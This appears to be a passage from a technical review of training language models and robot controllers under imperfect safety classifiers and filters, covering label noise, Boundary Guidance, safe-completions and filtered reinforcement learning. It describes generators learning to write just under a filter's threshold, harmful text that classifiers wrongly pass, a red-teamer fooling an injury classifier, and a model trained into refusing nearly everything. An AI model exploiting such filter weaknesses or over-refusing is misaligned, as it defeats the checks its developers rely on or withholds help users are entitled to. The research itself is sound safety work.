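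The best threshold for training depends on whether the checker's errors are related to content. If they are unrelated, the average training step is proportional to $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. This is 0.96 for the original threshold in the first section and 0.915 for the stricter one, so the original is better for training, even if a miss would do far more harm than a wrong flag in the deployed system.

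If errors depend on content, the classifier's average error rate matters less than its worst case. The classifier has to accept every kind of harmful output less often than it accepts the harmless alternatives. In the fiction example, it accepts harmful fiction 100% of the time and harmless outputs 80% of the time. A stricter threshold that accepted 50% of harmful fiction and 70% of harmless outputs would wrongly flag more harmless outputs, but it would remove the incentive to write harmful fiction.

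### Errors in safety labels

Safety classifiers and reward models learn from datasets that contain labelling mistakes. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found and fixed wrong labels on an average of 6.16% of items in 11 datasets built from well-known collections for training harmless language models. Models trained on the corrected labels performed better.

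A 6% error rate would be easy to correct for if the errors were random, but some kinds of item are much harder to label than others. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) relabelled a tenth of a widely used harmlessness dataset by hand and trained a small classifier on the new labels. The classifier was right on 81% of harmful items but only 52% of acceptable ones, where the label depends heavily on context.

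Which labels are wrong can also matter more than how many are wrong. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used the internal features of a reward model to decide which safety labels to change. Small changes to the data could make the resulting model noticeably safer or less safe without affecting its general chat performance.

Even so, researchers often simulate noise with random flips, as Rathi and Radford did with token labels. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reverses the labels on a fixed share of response pairs chosen uniformly at random.

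*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates separate error rates for each item. It corrects the labels used to train a reward model, one step earlier than the correction by Cai and colleagues. The method needs a small set of trusted labels, 5% of the training data in the main experiments. A small network predicts the two error rates for each remaining item, and the backward formula uses them to convert the item's noisy label into an estimate of the true one. The network learns to predict rates that make the items and their estimated labels as similar as possible to the trusted items and labels.

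On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgements, a reward model trained on the noisy labels without correction explained 65% of the variation in the correct labels. Correcting with a single error rate for all items raised this to 69%, and the full method raised it to 80%. Varying the error rate by item may not account for all of the gain from 69% to 80%, because the single-rate version also assumed that both kinds of error were equally common.

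More accurate rewards led to safer models. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, with each reward model. Its safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 0.665 with the uncorrected reward model, 0.749 with the best competing method and 0.794 with theirs. The order was the same on the other two safety benchmarks and for a second language model. These scores measure only safety, so some of the improvement could come from refusing more requests in general.

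This is the closest test of the idea on safety data, but the noise was simulated. Pan and colleagues flipped labels with probabilities based on another reward model's scores, so the errors did depend on content. Some of the trusted labels are probably wrong, because they came from the same dataset as the noisy ones, and that dataset belongs to a family that Zhu and colleagues audited. More importantly, the correction happens before reinforcement learning begins, so the model being trained can still move to kinds of output that the trusted set does not cover, and the reward model may score those wrongly.

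Another approach is to replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. A doubtful output can then get a middling reward, which limits the damage from a mistake near the threshold. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a reward model that reads a written set of safety rules and returns a calibrated score. According to the paper, models trained on this score stay safe while refusing fewer harmless requests. Ball and Haupt's Boundary Guidance also trains on a filter's score. However, Cai and colleagues note that many developers convert scores to yes-or-no rewards to make a checker harder to exploit. A model trained on a score can gain from every small change that raises it, even if the output is no safer.

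In mathematics, $R^*$ is at least well defined. *AlphaAlign* (2025) extends the idea to safety by defining the right response as a refusal to a harmful prompt and a helpful answer to a harmless one. A wrong label on a prompt would reverse the reward for every answer in its group, so repeated training on that prompt would teach the model the mistake. The noise model of Cai and colleagues instead flips each answer's verdict separately.

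The label on a prompt may also be a poor guide to the safety of the exchange. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) found only weak agreement between the two. In one comparison, annotators labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 8.5% of the exchanges ended in a harmful response. The study's two human annotators also labelled differently, so a developer measuring a classifier's error rates could get quite different values of $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ depending on whose labels they used.

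## Training a text generator for an imperfect output filter

A safety classifier often stays in place after training as a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. The filter still makes mistakes on live text, even if the training reward was corrected for the classifier's error rates. A developer can reduce the effect of those mistakes by letting the generator try again after a rejection, or make them less frequent by training the generator to write text that the filter classifies reliably.

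### Drawing again after a rejection

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) describes a story generator designed not to hurt its characters. The researchers, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, picked a simple task so that they could study very low failure rates. The generator, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on fan fiction, reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. A classifier with 304 million parameters scores the new sentence for whether it introduces an injury, counting illness and death as injuries. If the score is above the threshold, the generator writes a replacement. After 100 rejections, the system outputs nothing.

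Suppose the classifier accepts a random continuation of some prompt with probability $a$, and let $N$ be the expected number of draws. The first draw always happens, and with probability $1-a$ the process starts again:

$$N = 1 + (1-a)N, \quad \text{so} \quad N = \frac{1}{a}$$

If the classifier rejects a quarter of the sentences, the system needs 1.33 draws on average. If it rejects half, the system needs two. The reader gets a sentence either way, so a wrong flag adds only a little computation. By the rule in the first section, such a small penalty justifies a very low threshold.

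Ziegler and colleagues set their classifier's threshold at about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a test set of about 100,000 sentences, four versions of the classifier each missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious sentences and wrongly flagged 25% to 28% of the harmless ones. Human raters then compared a filtered continuation with an unfiltered one for each of 5,000 prompts. They preferred the filtered text 49.2% to 49.6% of the time, with ties counted as half and a failure to produce any text counted as a loss. A score of 50% would mean no loss of quality, so the strict thresholds barely reduced quality on this measure.

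The system needed more computation than expected from the false-positive rate. The classifiers rejected about 25% of random sentences but 50% to 60% of those drawn while the system was running, which means 2 to 2.5 draws per accepted sentence. This is probably because a few difficult prompts need far more draws than the rest. For example, if 97% of prompts have an acceptance rate of 77% and the other 3% have a rate of 2.5%, the average rejection rate across prompts is 25%. But the difficult prompts need an average of 40 draws each, which raises the overall average to about 2.5 draws and the share of rejected draws to nearly 60%.

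False positives also cluster around certain kinds of content. All four classifiers rejected a sentence in which a character who had already cut himself says it doesn't hurt. For some prompts, including one that opens with the smell of blood and rotting flesh, none of the sampled continuations passed. Sampling again can't help when the classifier flags every natural continuation of a story as an injury, and a quality score averaged over ordinary prompts barely reflects the loss.

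### What redrawing does to misses

Redrawing gives the generator more chances to produce an output that the classifier wrongly accepts, but this matters little on ordinary prompts. According to an appendix of *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), roughly 2 to 5 of every 100,000 final outputs contained an injury, compared with about 2.4% of unfiltered sentences. These estimates are based on very few misses, and their confidence intervals range from zero to as many as 10 in 100,000.

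Redrawing after each rejection is riskier when a prompt nearly always leads to harmful text. Suppose 99% of the continuations are harmful, and the classifier accepts 1% of harmful text and 75% of harmless text. Each draw has a 0.99% chance of producing harmful text that passes and a 0.75% chance of producing harmless text that passes, so 57% of the text that passes is harmful. With a limit of 100 draws, the system would output harmful text for this prompt about 47% of the time, compared with about 3% for a limit of three draws and 1% if it refused after the first rejection. A long run of rejections is a sign that the prompt is the problem, so a developer who expects hostile users should keep the limit low.

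People who looked for misses still found them. Ziegler and colleagues trained successive versions of the classifier on examples that had fooled earlier versions. This doubled the time their contractors needed to find a new miss with a word-substitution tool, from 13 minutes to 26. After about an hour, one researcher got a classifier to accept a sentence in which a character's heart explodes and he dies.

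Ziegler and colleagues say that further work is needed to test whether strict thresholds reduce output quality as little in open-ended generation in general. A story has many good next sentences, while a question about a drug dose has one right answer. If the filter wrongly rejects that answer, the next sample that passes may be a rewording of it or a wrong answer.

### Writing up to the threshold

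Many chat systems generate one answer and replace it with a refusal if the filter flags it. Ball and Haupt argue that it backfires to penalise the generator during training whenever the filter rejects its text, although this is a natural way to try to reduce refusals.

Suppose a generator can choose how much detail to include in an answer, from 0 to 1, and the answer's usefulness and classifier score both equal that amount. The filter rejects scores of 0.5 or more. If a rejected answer earns nothing, the most rewarding answer has slightly less than 0.5 units of detail. Near that score, the classifier can barely tell whether the text is harmful, and a small change in wording could reverse the verdict. Training therefore moves the generator's output to the region where the filter is most likely to block harmless text and to pass harmful text.

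Ball and Haupt's experiments don't test this claim directly, because none of their generators was trained only to avoid rejection. Their alternative, *Boundary Guidance*, rewards the generator for text that scores far from the filter's threshold in either direction, since the filter passes clearly safe text and can easily catch clearly harmful text.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Let $U_0(t)$ be the average value to the developer of passing an output with score $t$, and $U_1(t)$ the average value of rejecting it. Ball and Haupt assume that:

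- $U_0(t)$ never rises as the score rises.
- $U_1(t)$ never falls as the score rises.
- The threshold $\tau$ is optimal, so that $U_0(\tau) = U_1(\tau)$.

If the system makes the better of the two decisions at each score $t$, its value is $U(t) = \max\{U_0(t), U_1(t)\}$. By the theorem, $U$ is lowest at the threshold $\tau$ and never falls as the score moves away from it in either direction. Below $\tau$, rejecting an output is worth no more than it is at $\tau$, and passing one is worth no less. The two decisions are equally good at $\tau$, so passing is at least as good as rejecting below it, and the value of passing never rises as $t$ approaches $\tau$. The same argument applies above $\tau$ with passing and rejecting swapped.

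The assumption about $U_1$ holds if the probability of harm never falls as the score rises, rejecting harmful text is at least as valuable as rejecting harmless text, and the value of rejecting either kind never falls as the score rises. The assumption about $U_0$ holds under matching conditions. The condition on probability is the most likely to fail, because the classifier may confidently score some kind of harmful text as safe.

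The first section assigned a loss of 100 to a miss and 1 to a wrong flag. For an item that is harmful with probability $p$, the expected utility is therefore $U_0 = -100p$ if it is not flagged and $U_1 = -(1-p)$ if it is. At the cut-off of 1/101, either decision has an expected loss of 0.99. The expected loss of the better decision falls to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

The theorem does not establish which side of the threshold is better. A refused answer and a good answer may both be correct outcomes for the filter, but the good answer is more useful to someone with a harmless question. The value functions also describe a fixed generator. Training changes what the generator writes, so a score that reliably indicated safety before training may no longer do so.

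In the experiments, the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,y) = u(x,y) + |t(x,y) - 0.5|$$

where $u$ is a helpfulness score from a separate reward model. If $t$ is a true probability of harm, the chance that the filter's verdict is wrong is the smaller of $t$ and $1-t$. The distance from 0.5 is then exactly one half minus that chance, so the second term rewards text that the filter is likely to judge correctly.

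This works without rescaling only when the threshold is 0.5. With the strict threshold of 1/101, the distance $|t-\tau|$ is 0.01 for text that is certainly harmless and 0.99 for text that is certainly harmful, so the distance term would reward the harmful text about a hundred times as much. A developer with a strict filter would have to scale distances above and below the threshold separately, which Ball and Haupt did not test.

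### How well Boundary Guidance worked

Ball and Haupt trained Google's Gemma-2-9B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight chat models. The filter was Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier from Meta. They used GRPO, as in the previous section, and trained on 7,880 prompts: 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions.

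They tested each generator with the filter, before and after training. GPT-4.1 rated the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4 and for harmfulness from 0 to 3. Answers blocked by the filter automatically scored 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmfulness. The table lists helpfulness first and harmfulness second.

| Generator | Before training | Full reward | Distance term only | Helpfulness term only |
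|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 / 0.27 | 2.26 / 0.17 | 1.40 / 0.01 | 2.38 / 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 / 0.19 | 2.75 / 0.04 | 2.75 / 0.03 | 2.76 / 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 / 0.07 | 2.66 / 0.04 | 2.67 / 0.01 | 2.65 / 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 / 0.14 | 2.71 / 0.03 | 2.80 / 0.05 | 2.79 / 0.05 |

With the full reward, average harmfulness fell from 0.19 to 0.04 in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.14 to 0.03 in the 14-billion-parameter model, while helpfulness hardly changed. Harmfulness was low to begin with. An average of 0.19 could mean that 19% of answers were slightly harmful or that 6% were very harmful.

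The results in the last column make it less clear that the distance from the threshold caused the drop in harmfulness. Training the two larger Qwen models on helpfulness alone, with no signal from the filter, reduced harmfulness by about as much, probably because the reward model already gives low scores to many harmful answers. For the smallest model, training on helpfulness alone gave better results on both measures. The distance term clearly helped only Gemma, where training on helpfulness alone raised harmfulness from 0.07 to 0.11.

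Used alone, the distance term did about as well as the helpfulness reward on the two larger Qwen models and better on Gemma. A developer with a good filter but no reward model could therefore still train the generator.

Training moved the scores as intended. On jailbreak prompts, the share of the 14-billion-parameter model's answers that scored below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 92% to 100%. The filter would give those answers the same verdicts at any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, so an error in setting the threshold would do little damage. But only 8% of answers scored within that range before training, and the figures don't separate clearly safe answers from clearly harmful ones.

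The results also differed between kinds of prompt, which the averages don't show. In the same model, helpfulness on harmful questions fell from 2.89 to 2.56, and harmfulness on them fell from 0.33 to 0.07. On ordinary prompts, harmfulness was zero before and after. The overall trade-off would therefore differ in a deployment with a different mix of users.

### When training made the system worse

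When the smallest model was trained on the distance term alone, it learned to refuse nearly everything, and its helpfulness on ordinary prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. A refusal is clearly safe, so it gets close to the maximum reward whatever the prompt.

Weaker filters caused a milder version of the same problem. Ball and Haupt trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the distance term with two smaller classifiers in place of Llama Guard 2:

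| Filter | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 (8 billion parameters) | 2.72 / 0.19 | 2.75 / 0.03 |
| ShieldGemma (2 billion) | 2.99 / 0.46 | 2.10 / 0.11 |
| Granite Guardian HAP (125 million) | 3.02 / 0.50 | 2.71 / 0.14 |

They conclude that the method needs a filter of some minimum strength. That is fair if the aim is to improve safety without reducing helpfulness. But the bottom row can also be read more hopefully, because training the generator made up for most of the difference between the filters. The trained generator with the 125-million-parameter filter scored 2.71 and 0.14, about as good as the untrained generator with Llama Guard 2, a filter 64 times the size. This is one comparison with one generator, and it is unclear why training with such a small classifier had this effect, since that classifier detects toxic language rather than dangerous instructions.

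The results also depend on the training method and the judge. When Ball and Haupt replaced GRPO with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, neither score of the 7-billion-parameter model changed significantly. When they replaced GPT-4.1 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge of the distance-only models, the 14-billion-parameter model still improved on both measures. The 7-billion-parameter model's harmfulness still fell from 0.47 to 0.07, but its helpfulness also fell, from 3.03 to 2.79.

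All of these results come from single training runs. The significance tests compare scores across prompts, so they don't measure how much results would vary between runs. The generators also wrote at most 96 tokens per answer in training, perhaps 70 words. Dangerous detail often comes later in an answer, and a filter may judge a long document less reliably than its opening. Ball and Haupt also didn't test a generator with a filter other than the one it trained with.

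### Rewarding clearly harmful text

The distance term rewards an answer with a harm score of 1 as much as an answer with a score of 0. Ball and Haupt intend this, because the filter will block the first answer. This design makes the system's safety depend on the filter being present and catching that text. If the developer turns the filter off, or someone copies the generator's weights, nothing blocks what the generator has learned to write.

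The full reward makes the incentive worse in one respect, because it adds the helpfulness score even when the filter would block the answer. A generator can therefore be rewarded for helpful text that no user will see. Counting helpfulness only for answers that pass would remove this reward but bring back the incentive to write answers that score just under the threshold.

Whether a generator drifts towards harmful text probably depends on how it responds before this training. Suppose it answers a risky prompt with five refusals that score 0.02 and three evasive replies that score 0.6. The distance term gives each refusal 0.48 and each evasive reply 0.1, so training favours refusals. If the five refusals were instead harmful instructions that scored 0.98, they would also earn 0.48 each, and training would favour them. The chat models in these experiments had already learned to refuse many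 harmful requests, so the results may not carry over to a generator that hasn't.

In one of Ball and Haupt's variants, a classifier first judges whether the prompt is safe. Training then rewards lower harm scores for answers to safe prompts and higher harm scores for answers to unsafe ones, on the theory that blatant text is easier to catch. The number of answers the filter blocked from the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 33 to 305, but harmfulness also rose, from 0.14 to 0.27, and helpfulness fell from 2.77 to 2.52.

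Some of the harmful answers that got through the filter looked partly like refusals or warnings. One apologized, then offered to list illegal online communities. Another gave tips for cheating on a maths exam and added that cheating is wrong. The apology and the warning may have lowered the filter's scores, though Ball and Haupt did not test this.

The standard version of Boundary Guidance, which uses only the distance term, did not have this effect. Harmfulness fell or stayed at zero for every model on every kind of prompt. But those scores cover the generator and filter together, and a blocked answer counts as harmless, so they don't measure how harmful the generator's own text had become.

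Harmful text that the classifier confidently scores as safe is more dangerous than blatantly harmful text, because it receives the full reward and also reaches the user. The harmful fiction discussed in the previous section is an example. If the classifier scores it at 0.01, the distance term gives it a reward of 0.49, as much as a perfectly safe answer would receive, and its helpfulness reward may be higher. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method could increase this kind of output.

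### Judging the answer instead of the request

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 using a reward that gives no credit for clearly harmful text. OpenAI's earlier models learned to sort requests into those to answer fully and those to refuse. When they sorted a request wrongly, they either refused a harmless user or gave a malicious one a full answer.

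Sorting requests is also difficult when the wording hides the purpose. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, an earlier model, for the specifications of a circuit to ignite a pyrotechnic material. It answered fully when the request was written like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

*Safe-completion* training judges the answer. A first stage teaches the model to choose between answering directly, giving only safe general information, and refusing with an explanation and alternatives. A reinforcement learning stage then rewards each answer with the product of two learned scores:

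$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here $s$ is 1 for an answer within OpenAI's usage rules, 0 for a severe violation and something in between for a minor one. The helpfulness score $h$ also ranges from 0 to 1. An answer can score high on it by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives.

To see the difference from Boundary Guidance, suppose both rewards use the same helpfulness score and the harm score $t$ equals $1-s$.

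| Answer to a risky request | Helpfulness | Harm score | Safe-completion reward | Boundary Guidance reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full harmful instructions | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Instructions with some detail removed | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Safe overview with alternatives | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The product ranks the safe overview first, while the sum ranks the harmful instructions first. A reward model that gives lower scores to harmful text would narrow or reverse the gap under the sum.

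The product also tolerates a moderate wrong flag. If the safety model mistakenly gives the safe overview $s = 0.5$, the overview's reward falls to 0.3, still above the 0.1 for a bare refusal. A yes-or-no classifier that wrongly flagged the overview would cut its reward to zero, and training would favour the refusal. Neither reward protects against a confident miss, because the full instructions earn the maximum reward if the safety model gives them $s = 1$.

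### Results for safe-completions

To isolate the effect of the training method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one to refuse unsafe requests and the other using safe-completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and used another model to grade the responses.

The safe-completion version was safer on *dual-use* prompts, where the purpose is unclear and the information could be used for good or harm. On clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts, the two versions were about equally safe overall, although the safe-completion version did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Helpfulness was measured only on safe answers. It rose a little on harmless and dual-use prompts, and by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4 on malicious prompts. Much of that last gain could come from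 more informative refusals, because a bare refusal scores 1 and general safety advice scores 2.

Human reviewers also compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's usage rules. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained answers. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained answer more helpful 30% of the time. These ratings are a useful check because an automatic grader that applies the developer's own rules could miss the same errors as the reward.

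The remaining failures were also milder. Reviewers rated a third fewer of the safe-completion version's answers as clearly unsafe. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the two versions were about equally safe, and the safe-completion version was about half a point more helpful. In a separate comparison of released models on the same prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This comparison is weaker evidence for the training method because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

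In a system with an output filter, milder failures reduce the harm done by each miss. By the first section's argument, that would allow a more lenient filter. But Yuan and colleagues graded the models' answers and did not report how the models work with a filter, so the effect on the best threshold is unknown. Milder failures might also be closer to the filter's threshold than blatant ones, which Boundary Guidance is designed to avoid.

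Judging answers does not prevent every mistake about users. GPT-5 withheld the figures for the pyrotechnic circuit, so a licensed fireworks technician would not get them. Instead of a bare refusal, the technician would get pointers to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and an offer of help with a checklist. The model must also still judge intent in some cases, because OpenAI's rules require it to refuse a user who states a clear intention to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

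*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between answering and refusing, but steers the response towards explanations and constructive alternatives. A harmless user who is wrongly refused still doesn't get the answer, but may get something else useful.

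## Training robot controllers with the safety filter switched on

A safety filter that changes one of a robot's actions also changes everything that follows, because each action starts from wherever the last one left the robot. A chatbot, by contrast, can generate another answer when an output filter rejects its first.

In robotics, a *safety filter* sits between the controller, which is the policy that proposes actions, and the motors. It checks each proposed action, often dozens of times a second, and replaces any it judges unsafe, usually with the nearest action it accepts. The filter has to look ahead, because a robot that hasn't crashed yet may already be unable to avoid crashing. For example, a cart that moves towards a wall at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, so the filter must start braking it at least 2 metres from the wall.

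Engineers can add the safety filter after training a controller or keep the filter on during training. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a controller trained without the filter may never learn to act safely, while one trained with it may come to rely on it.

### A robot stuck behind its filter

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes four steps, and the third crosses a patch of floor that may be wet. A detour takes six steps. A controller trained without a filter, on a dry floor, learns the direct route because it earns 6 points and the detour earns 4.

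Engineers then add a filter that replaces the step onto the patch with standing still. The robot takes two steps, but when the controller proposes the third, the filter keeps the robot in place. Nothing has changed, so the controller keeps proposing the same step until the episode ends after 20 steps with a score of -20. On real robots this conflict can cause *chattering*, a jerky motion in which the controller repeatedly pushes the robot against a limit and the filter counteracts it.

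If the controller trains with the filter on, the direct route also scores -20 in training, so the controller learns the detour. If the patch is dry, the false positive lowers the score by 2 points instead of 26.

This changes how strict the filter should be. Suppose a controller loses 100 points for crossing a wet patch. When the filter blocks the step, the first controller loses 26 points and the second loses 2, whether or not the floor is wet. The filter should therefore block the first controller when the chance of a wet floor is above 26%, and the second when it is above 2%.

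### Three changes to training

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested this approach on small drones. Their filter is not learned. It uses a physics model to search for a safe path over the next 20 time steps, with an allowance for errors in the model. They made three changes to training:

- **Filtering actions.** The filter corrects the controller's actions during training as well as in use. The learning algorithm treats the filter as part of the environment, so it links each proposed action to whatever happened after the correction.
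- **Penalising corrections.** The reward falls by $\alpha \lVert u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{executed}} \rVert^2$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. Larger corrections cost more.
- **Safe starts.** Each episode begins in a state from which the filter can find a safe path.

In simulation, the drone had five seconds to fly a figure-eight that went slightly outside its permitted area, so it could not follow the path perfectly without breaking a limit. It earned up to 1 point at each of 250 steps, depending on how closely it followed the path. The score doesn't count broken limits. The table gives average scores for controllers trained with none of the changes and with all three.

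| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best penalty for broken limits | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

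With the filter on, the best of these controllers scored about 7% higher than the plain controller, but only 2% higher than one trained with a simple penalty for breaking limits. On a real drone, the three changes raised the score by 20% over the plain controller and by 1.4% over one trained with such a penalty.

The gains in training were larger. Controllers trained with filtered actions and safe starts reached 80% of their final score in a tenth as many training steps as the plain controller, and needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a score of 200. Each step took about five times as long to compute, so the saving matters most when training uses a real robot or a slow simulator. The best controller's motor commands also changed less than half as fast as the plain controller's, a sign of less chattering.

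### Dependence on the filter

The third column of the table shows how much some controllers depended on the filter. With $\alpha = 1$, removing the filter cut the score from 214.1 to 31.2. A filter may replace many unsafe proposals with the same safe action, so they all earn the same task reward. Unless the correction penalty is large enough, training does little to make the controller propose the safe action itself.

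At $\alpha = 10$, the score was the same with and without the filter. The correction penalty discourages proposals that the filter would have to change, a role similar to that of Boundary Guidance for text generators. Every controller still broke limits once the filter was off, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against removing it.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove the filter after training, because humanoid robots have limited computing power and noisy sensors. They first trained a simple simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles and tested it in 1,000 random layouts. The controller trained with the filter as its only safety measure succeeded in 98.8% of layouts with the filter on, but only 38.7% with it off. A controller trained with no safety measures succeeded more often than that, in 51.4% of layouts.

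Training with both the filter and a penalty for unsafe proposals raised the success rate without the filter to 92.7%. The penalty alone gave 91.9%, so filtering during training made almost no difference once the filter was removed. The gap was wider when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion, with 91.7% for the filter and penalty together and 87.6% for the penalty alone. They also trained a humanoid robot with both, and it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running.

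Engineers can also phase the filter out during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes applying it with a probability that falls gradually, so that the controller starts to experience the results of its own unsafe actions. This suits cases where the filter is overcautious and a mistake in training does little damage.

A controller's dependence on the filter can cause harm even if nobody removes the filter. Suppose a filter misses 2% of unsafe actions. If a controller proposes unsafe actions 1% of the time, the robot executes 2 of them in every 10,000 actions. If the controller has learned to rely on the filter and proposes them 40% of the time, the robot executes 80. Training with the filter on can therefore make a controller more tolerant of false positives but less tolerant of misses. A correction penalty reduces unsafe proposals,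 but it also applies to harmless actions that the filter wrongly flags.

### When a filter costs no performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not lower the best performance that a safe controller can reach, even though the filter takes options away from the controller.

Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states from which the robot can avoid failure forever. For the cart, this means every state with enough room to brake. In a state $s$ within this set, an action is safe if the next state is certain to be in $\Omega^*$ too. Call the set of safe actions $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$. If the controller proposes action $a$, the filter executes $\phi(s,a)$. The filter is perfect if it meets two conditions:

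1. It executes only safe actions: $\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ for every $a$.
2. It leaves safe actions alone: $\phi(s,a) = a$ for every $a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$.

The theorem also assumes that every training episode starts in $\Omega^*$, that rewards are bounded, and that the robot's physics, the rewards and the filter don't change over time. According to the theorem, the robot then never fails during training, and a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter on. In addition, if a controller comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score with the filter on, then running it through the same filter gives a score within $\varepsilon$ of the best any never-failing controller could achieve.

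The proof of the last claim compares two equations. With the filter on, the best achievable value $V(s)$ satisfies

$$V(s) = \sup_{a} \left\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)\big] \right\}$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma < 1$ discounts later rewards. Here $a$ ranges over all possible proposals. By the first condition, $\phi(s,a)$ is always a safe action. By the second, the controller can obtain any safe action by proposing it. Choosing the best proposal is therefore the same as choosing the best safe action, so this is also the equation for the best controller that never fails. The equation has only one solution, so the two best values are equal.

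The theorem covers the end point of training, not how quickly a controller reaches it. It also applies only to the controller with its filter on, so it is compatible with the dependence described above.

### Which condition a learned filter breaks

A learned filter that blocks a safe action breaks the second condition. By the same argument, the controller can then at best learn to use the remaining actions as well as possible. In the wet-floor example, it loses 2 points. If the filter also wrongly blocked the detour, the robot could not reach the goal however long it trained.

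A filter that permits an unsafe action breaks the first condition. The controller can then choose that action, and training favours it if it earns more reward than the alternatives, just as training favours harmful fiction when a safety classifier always accepts it. Robots have one advantage over text generators, which is that a crash in training is usually obvious, and if it ends the episode, the controller loses the rewards it would have earned later.

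Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car, both using a learned fallback controller that tries to keep the car safe. The first relied on a learned score of how safe the car's situation was. The second simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 fallback actions, and allowed the action only if the car came safely to rest.

In one task the car drove to a goal among pillars, and in the other it circled quickly inside a walled area. In five training runs per task, the second filter allowed no violations. The first filter allowed some, but fewer than occurred with two standard training methods that used no filter. Controllers trained with either filter scored at least as well as those trained with the standard methods. Checking each proposal by simulation therefore restored the first condition, but it needs a simulator that matches the real robot.

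### Keeping the same learned filter

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called S2C (Safety to Competence). S2C first trains a safety filter against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the controller with the finished filter on and no penalty for corrections, and uses the same filter after training. The paper extends the theorem to games between two robots. If both have perfect filters and each has learned a best response to the other, neither could do better by switching to another safe strategy.

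The test was a game between four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. In the symmetric version, each robot tries to reach the other's end first. In the asymmetric version, one attacks and the other defends. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers compared S2C with four ways of training without a filter, then added S2C's filter to the resulting controllers. The table gives the percentage of games won, then the percentage without a safety violation.

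| Training method | Symmetric, no filter | Symmetric, with filter | Asymmetric, no filter | Asymmetric, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the episode at a violation | 56.0 / 84.2 | 51.3 / 87.6 | 68.1 / 69.7 | 46.0 / 69.1 |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8 / 75.9 | 53.5 / 89.2 | 51.4 / 68.9 | 41.6 / 76.6 |
| Violation budget (CPO) | 37.6 / 65.3 | 40.5 / 84.3 | 22.3 / 46.9 | 30.6 / 71.4 |
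| Violation budget with adaptive penalty | 37.2 / 69.1 | 44.6 / 91.5 | 63.0 / 67.6 | 49.5 / 75.7 |
| S2C | – | 76.5 / 90.0 | – | 77.5 / 87.9 |

In the symmetric game, adding the filter after training made the other robots safer but changed their win rates little. In the asymmetric game, it lowered the win rate for three of the four methods by 10 to 22 percentage points. Every "with filter" column used the same filter, so S2C's lead over the other controllers in those columns comes from how it trained its controller.

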